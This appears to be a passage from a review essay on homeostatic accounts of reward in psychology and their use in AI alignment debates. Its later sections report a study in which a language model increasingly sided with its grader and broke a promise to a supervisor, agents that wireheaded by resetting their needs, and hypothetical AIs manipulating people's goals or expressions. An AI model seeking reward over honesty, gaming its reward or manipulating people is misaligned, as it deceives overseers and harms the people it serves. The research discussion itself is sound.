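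Their shopping example has a different problem. Suppose a shopper likes two cameras equally, one better and the other cheaper. If the shop adds a third that is better and more expensive than both, shoppers tend to favour the first, which is now the compromise. Juechems and Summerfield explain this by saying that people aim for high quality and a low price together. But if those setpoints are fixed, the third camera doesn't change how far the other two are from them, so the two should remain tied. The explanation works only if the setpoints change with the options on display. The model allows this, but setpoints that change so easily are hardly lasting personal goals.

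### Goal attainment in human learning

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, tested whether reaching a goal acts as a reward in its own right. They started from the finding that people value an outcome by comparing it with the alternatives. In their model, the reward that a person learns from is a mixture:

reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × outcome

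The goal signal is 1 if the person has made the best choice available and 0 otherwise. The weight ω runs from 0, if she learns only from the points she receives, to 1, if she learns only from whether she reached her goal. The main alternative, range adaptation, rescales each outcome by its position between the worst and best available.

Their largest data set came from an earlier experiment in which 800 participants learned by trial and error to choose between the two symbols in a pair. In some pairs, the better symbol gave 10 points three-quarters of the time and the worse one gave 10 a quarter of the time. Other pairs had the same odds but gave only 1 point. The experimenters then offered a choice between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. Participants chose the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent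 of the time, significantly less than chance.

The mixture can reproduce this mistake. In a simplified example, points are rescaled so that 10 counts as 1, and the goal signal is 1 whenever a symbol gives the most points its pair can give. At the average fitted ω of 0.56, the 10-point symbol has a learned value of 0.25 and the 1-point symbol has one of 0.45. Someone who had learned to choose the 1-point symbol would therefore still prefer it, even though it gives fewer points.

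Range adaptation makes the same prediction here, so Molinaro and Collins compared how well each model fitted individual participants. Their own model best fitted about 34 per cent of them, range adaptation 19 per cent, and standard RL 8 per cent. Two other models best fitted the rest. Participants also had a higher ω when the experiment showed them the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen, which makes it easier to tell whether they had reached the goal.

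Three options can distinguish the models more clearly than two. If the options pay 14, 50 and 86 points, range adaptation values the middle one exactly halfway between the other two, whereas it counts as a failure under the goal signal whenever the best option is available. Molinaro and Collins used these amounts in a preregistered experiment. Their model described behaviour better than range adaptation did, and the result held in a replication and a control experiment.

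This is better evidence than the zoo that goals affect what people find rewarding, because participants stayed attached to a goal even when it lost them points. But it supports only part of the setpoint account. The model keeps an external reward, which gets nearly half the weight, and its goal signal is all-or-nothing, whereas homeostatic reward measures gradual progress. The goal also came from the experimenters, who had asked participants to find the better option.

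### Why the explanation becomes circular

It is safe to assume that the setpoints for hunger and thirst are innate, but nobody is born wanting to be a lawyer. In standard RL, an agent chooses a goal for the reward it expects. If reward is progress towards a goal, as Juechems and Summerfield argue, this explanation becomes circular. They say that they "do not know how goals are computed".

Suppose a student has a drive of 3 from her existing needs and considers adopting a career goal that is 4 units away. Under the drive equation with Euclidean distance, adopting the goal raises her drive to 5. If that rise counts as negative reward, she loses 2 immediately and gets back at most 2 later, after discounting, so she should never adopt the goal for its own sake. If the rise doesn't count, she gains 2 whenever she adopts such a goal and reaches it, so her best plan is to keep inventing easy ones.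 Neither rule is a sensible way to choose a career, so the model needs some other standard for judging goals.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest three sources of goals. The first is a hierarchy of means and ends that starts from a simple need. A hungry person needs money for food, which requires a job, which may require a law degree. Because this chain starts from an innate setpoint, it avoids the circle. But it makes the career only a means to food and comfort, which standard RL can already explain through learned values, and it gives no obvious reason to climb a mountain. The second source is social influence, since people adopt goals from friends and advertising. This explains how goals spread, but not why a person takes up one friend's ambition and ignores another's. Third, they think that goal-setting is probably partly arbitrary and tied to a person's identity. This would end the search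 for further reasons, but it would leave part of the choice unexplained.

### Reward signals as evidence

In his May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx makes two objections to the view that reward is the achievement of acquired goals, which he attributes to Juechems and Summerfield among others. The first is that the view leads to a regress. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs something to optimize, but the ultimate goal was supposed to play that role. The second is that acquired goals don't fit the function of a reward signal, which has to be simple enough to update the brain's estimates from moment to moment, as the taste of calories can. A goal such as proving the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, is very different from such a signal.

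The regress has force if people acquire goals by working out which ones are worth having, but less if they copy a friend's goal or pick one arbitrarily, because neither process has to optimize anything. Juechems and Summerfield could respond to the mismatch by saying that progress provides frequent signals, such as each lemma a mathematician proves. But the mathematician still has to judge whether a lemma brings the proof nearer, which takes far more thought than tasting sugar.

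De Font-Reaulx also rejects the opposite view, that reward is just the innate signal from things like food, sex and pain. Science and love would then be only means of producing such signals. He argues that both views wrongly make one thing both the teaching signal and the target of behaviour. He proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximize. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help the brain judge how far away an object is but are not themselves distances.

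In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines how much basic value each event has. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ, revises them after each observation, and acts on the resulting average. If its reward signals are right on average, it can also learn by ordinary RL, correcting its estimates whenever an outcome is better or worse than expected. Reasoning can change the estimates too. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

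This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's treatment of saccharin, in which a sweet taste is a fallible estimate of what food will do for the body. It also explains why the student can have a reason to change her goal, which a fixed cognitive setpoint doesn't. If she hates her first job in a law firm, she has evidence that being a lawyer is worth less than she thought.

The regress stops because basic value never changes, only the estimates of it. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes the estimates accurate, which is a serious gap. He says learning fails if, for example, basic value is healthy eating but the reward signal tracks sugar. To call the signal misleading in a real person, we need to know what makes healthy eating, rather than sugar, her basic value. So the original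 question about where value comes from becomes a question about where θ comes from.

### A single fixed objective

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a January 2026 review, stops the regress by placing one permanent objective above all other goals. Drives such as thirst serve this objective temporarily, and goals such as walking to a well serve the drives. The review discusses several candidates for the objective, but its main example is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states. Entropy measures this variety, and it is higher when there are more possibilities and they are more equally likely.

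A wish for variety can lead an agent to seek water. Suppose an agent normally has four equally likely actions on each step, which gives 2 bits of entropy, and discounts the future with γ = 0.9. If it stays where it is, it dies of thirst after five steps and collects a discounted total of 8.2 bits. If it walks down a corridor to water, it has no choice of action for five steps but has four on every step after that, for a discounted total of 11.8 bits. It therefore walks to the water, even though it is not rewarded for drinking.

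A fixed objective also gives an animal something to do once it has met its bodily needs. The review notes that an agent that only minimizes its distance from homeostatic states could stay forever in a dark room with enough food and water. Juechems and Summerfield can avoid this by adding cognitive setpoints, but then they must explain where those come from. The maximum occupancy principle also has an absurd implication, that a gambler would never leave a roulette table because it offers so many possible bets.

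The principle explains why a person might want an education, which opens up many futures, better than why she would want to be a lawyer in particular. If law and medicine offer about equal variety, the objective doesn't favor either. The principle has more trouble explaining why people deliberately give up options, as a committed vegetarian does, or someone who devotes her life to a single proof. Juechems and Summerfield could treat these commitments as ways of gaining variety in thought or later in life, but unless that variety can be measured independently of what people choose, the explanation will fit almost any choice, as Barto's account of reward does.

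## The account in arguments about AI agents

Juechems and Summerfield wrote about animals and people, and their article has had only a modest direct influence on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Its clearest use concerns a proposal that AI agents should learn what humans value and act on it. This proposal requires some account of what human values are.

### Learning what people value

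In *AI alignment and human reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether human reward functions are the right thing for an AI to learn. He points out that people value things in several ways. They are disposed to choose some options over others, and they have desires and beliefs about what is good. If reinforcement learning describes how they learn, they also have reward functions.

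He defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when learning. Food, sex and some social contact count as good, and injury counts as bad. Ice cream and particular friendships are not in the function, because people have to learn to value them. The reward function is an attractive target because it is more basic than a person's other values, which she learned from it and which vary with her circumstances.

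Butlin judges a target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. A high-reward life would be fairly good by this test. It would contain plenty of food, little pain, and friends and family, provided that only real relationships give the full social reward. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think, the life would also contain knowledge and skill.

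Butlin then gives three reasons for doubt. If Barto is right that the RL agent is only one component of the mind, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. If pleasure is reward, a machine that fed someone pleasant simulated experiences could also produce one, and many philosophers deny that such a life would be good. Finally, people may have no single reward function, because the brain's several learning systems may use different ones. They may even have none at all, because RL may be a poor model of human valuation, a possibility for which Butlin cites Juechems and Summerfield.

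Their article supports a narrower conclusion. The homeostatic model contains a reward function, but that function doesn't fit Butlin's definition because people learn their cognitive setpoints, so part of what they find rewarding is not innate. An AI that recovered only the innate part would overlook a student's wish to be a lawyer or treat it as a means to food and comfort.

If the model is right, an AI would also have to learn more than a list of what people like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues for going further than preferences, notes that most alignment work represents human values as preferences, sometimes called "reward" or "utility". An AI that gave each outcome a fixed value might watch a very thirsty person drink and then keep bringing her water after she had had enough. To avoid this, it would have to estimate both her current state and her setpoints,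 but the same choice can fit many combinations of the two. For example, someone who turns down overtime may have a low income target, or may have almost reached a high one.

Setpoints would also be a risky target for an AI. An AI can reduce a person's drive by changing either her state or her setpoints. If a student is 4 units away from being a lawyer, the AI could help her through law school or talk her out of wanting to go. Both bring the distance to zero, and talking her out of it takes less effort. If an AI talked a woman out of all her ambitions, she would score perfectly, but her life might not be good, so the target fails Butlin's test. The AI would need a further standard for which goals people should keep, and Juechems and Summerfield don't offer one.

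Kaj Sotala, who has written about how to define human values for an AI to learn, recommended the article online to readers who want to understand those values. He did not extend its model.

### Three claims about reward

Juechems and Summerfield argue that reward does not come from outside the organism. Two well-known works on AI each make a different claim, although their titles seem to continue the same debate. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a network trained by RL need not pursue its reward.

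The reward paradox doesn't apply to trained AI systems because, as Juechems and Summerfield note, a researcher designs their reward functions. David Silver and Richard Sutton later asked a similar question about future agents, in a passage quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*: "Where do rewards come from, if not from human data?" They answer that an agent connected to the world will have plenty of signals to base a reward on. But a signal such as a temperature reading is only an observation until something determines whether a higher number is better, which a designer can do for an AI system.

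Turner considers what reward does to a network during training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward. Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not a tendency to seek reward.

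Turner argues that selecting for networks that get a lot of reward need not produce networks that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

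His claim could be true whether or not Juechems and Summerfield are right. The robot may not pursue its reward even though that reward comes from outside, and a drug user may pursue reward signals even though her own brain generates them.

Silver's hypothesis also doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, since a reward computed from an animal's hydration could drive intelligent behaviour as well as a game score could. One of his co-authors, Satinder Singh, also led the work on the simulated bird, whose reward function came from a search that stood in for evolution. Juechems and Summerfield describe game-playing programs as a "proof of concept" that intelligent behaviour can emerge under the reward hypothesis. They object to RL as an account of animals in nature, which is compatible with thinking that RL can build intelligent machines.

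Turner's view and that of Silver and colleagues may be compatible, although they seem to conflict more directly. *Reward is enough* proposes that maximizing reward is sufficient for intelligence, not that it is necessary, so an intelligent robot that cared only about rubbish would not refute it. Training could also select for high reward and produce an intelligent network with some other aim. Reward would then have been enough to create the intelligence without becoming the network's goal.

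The published objections to Silver's hypothesis concern other matters. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that existing systems owe their intelligence to representations that researchers built into them, which the hypothesis leaves out. *Reward is not enough* (2022) points to a dilemma in controlling such agents. Tight constraints may determine more of an agent's behaviour than the reward does, while loose ones may let it do things nobody wanted.

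### Evidence that training can teach a model to seek reward

Whether a given network pursues reward is an empirical question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far the behaviour of OpenAI's language model o3 depended on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They examined the model at several stages of one RL run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

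They made two copies of the model from each stage and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then took a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

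| Stage of the RL run | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise far less often in the right-hand column, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often there. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

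These results don't refute the claim that a trained network need not pursue reward, since one network may pursue it while others don't. They do weaken Turner's further view that there is little reason to focus on AI systems that mainly optimize reward. O3 is a language model that went through RL after its initial training, and Turner had written that he had not yet analysed such models. He had also allowed that varied training might reinforce thoughts about reward, because those thoughts help in every task, while skill at mazes helps only in mazes.

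The experiment doesn't show whether the late model values the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might also please its grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. The experiment also had only one run, which stopped before the safety training that might have changed the result.

### Whether bounded goals are safer

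If an AI does pursue its reward, a homeostatic reward might be safer than one that can grow without limit. As an invented example, suppose a robot has to stock a warehouse. One plan delivers 100 boxes for certain. Another has a 1 per cent chance of seizing a factory and delivering a million boxes, and otherwise delivers none. If each box earns 1 point, the second plan earns 10,000 points on average and the first only 100. But if the robot has a setpoint of 100 boxes and its reward is how much closer it gets to that number, the first plan still earns 100 points, while success in the second overshoots by 999,900 boxes and earns a large negative reward.

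Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have made this case and proposed a set of benchmarks, small simulated worlds in which the agent has homeostatic or otherwise bounded objectives. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, reports their argument that such objectives reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Having several needs should also help, because an agent that keeps pursuing one need after it is met gains little and neglects the rest.

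A bounded goal can still give an agent reasons to take extreme actions. If the warehouse's stock runs down over time, the robot has to keep replacing it, and controlling the suppliers might be the surest way to do so. The setpoint limits how many boxes the robot tries to keep in stock but not what it will do to get them, and the robot gives no weight to anything without a setpoint.

Metoyer tested a more specific hope, that a bounded reward is not worth exploiting through wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. He gave simulated agents needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows a little on every step. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent's reward is the fall in drive plus a separate reward for completing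 the task.

The agents worked in two grid mazes. In the first, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The second also had a key and a locked door, but the task was to pick up a ball within 270 steps. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. This action didn't help with the task, but using it at the start earned an immediate reward of 0.75.

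All the agents learned with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. In the first maze, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task without the reset action, and only 2 of 80 did with it. In the second maze, all 20 runs solved the task without the reset action, and none of 20 did with it. A signal that the agent could satisfy by itself was worse than no signal. In one setting of the first maze, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone. Adding the three needs raised this to 20, and adding the reset action as well reduced it to 1.

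A small penalty for each use of the reset action solved the problem in that setting. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough.

### A failure of learning

The agents gave up the task even though finishing it would have earned them more reward. The homeostatic reward has an upper bound, so an agent that never finishes can earn at most its starting drive of 0.75, however often it resets its needs. An agent that resets its needs once and then goes straight to the goal earns about 0.7 for its needs and almost 1 for the task. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze. On every layout, the best routes he tried that reset the needs once or twice and then solved the task earned at least 1.46 with discounting. When he replayed the trained agents on the first maze's layouts,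 they typically earned about 0.7.

The best available behaviour therefore completes the task with a little wireheading along the way, but PPO failed to learn it. The agents were not skilled at wireheading either. Their choices remained close to random, and when their needs grew slowly, they used the reset action less often than they would have by chance. They picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door.

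Metoyer suggests an explanation that he has not tested. An agent choosing at random among seven actions resets its needs about 91 times in 640 steps. This keeps its drive low and earns it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The frequent small rewards may then make it harder for the agent to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A related failure occurred without any reset action. In the first maze, some agents with fast-growing needs learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved a need. At one growth rate, 9 of 20 runs ended this way, and at a faster rate, 18 of 20 did. The strategy was poor because the other two needs stayed near their maximum. Agents in the second maze also did this briefly, but then stopped.

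These experiments matter for arguments based on what a rational agent would do. De Font-Reaulx, for example, holds that an agent that treats reward signals as evidence of value would not wirehead, because it would only be misleading itself, and offers this as a lesson for AI safety. That may be true of an ideal agent, but PPO failed in a case where an ideal agent would have succeeded. A designer therefore has to consider which behaviour a learning algorithm will find, as well as which behaviour its reward function favours.

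Two small mazes cannot show how common the problem is. Metoyer used one algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout, and the reset action was always available. Another algorithm, or one that explored differently, might have found the goal. The mazes also provide little evidence about Pihlakas and Pyykkö's main argument, because an agent in them can waste its time but can't do anything extreme, such as seize a factory.

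### Tying one agent's needs to another's

A homeostatic agent that has only its own needs has no reason to care about anyone else's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested two ways of changing this. They cite Juechems and Summerfield among their sources for the homeostatic definition of reward. They modelled their simplest world on experiments in which monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent has food and on each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low on each step, and only food restores it.

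Some of the agents with food could observe the partner's energy. Others could not, but half of the partner's drive was added to their own. A third group had both. The agents that could only observe the partner's energy hardly ever shared, just like agents without that information. Those with only the added drive shared often, and those with both learned to pass food mainly when the partner's energy was low. The pattern was the same in two larger worlds where the agents had to fetch and carry the food.

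In the simplest world, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. If an agent with high energy passes food to a partner with low energy, it takes on a 10 per cent risk of becoming hungry, which adds about 0.29 to its expected drive. Without the link, it gets nothing in return. With the link, feeding the partner lowers the first agent's drive by half of the partner's 2.9 reduction, or about 1.5. This is more than the 0.29 increase, so passing the food is worthwhile.

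The result in this world thus follows almost directly from the reward that Yoshida and Man chose, though it usefully shows that knowing about a need is different from being moved by it. The ability to read human distress perfectly would not by itself make an AI try to relieve it.

In a further experiment, the agents could not see the partner's energy directly and had to infer it from an outward expression, which they learned to read by comparing their own expressions with their own energy. They still learned to share when the partner's inferred drive counted towards their own. But such an agent responds to its estimate of the partner's need, which it could lower by feeding the partner or by changing the partner's expression. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to change the expression alone, but an AI that talks to people could do so by persuading them to stop complaining.
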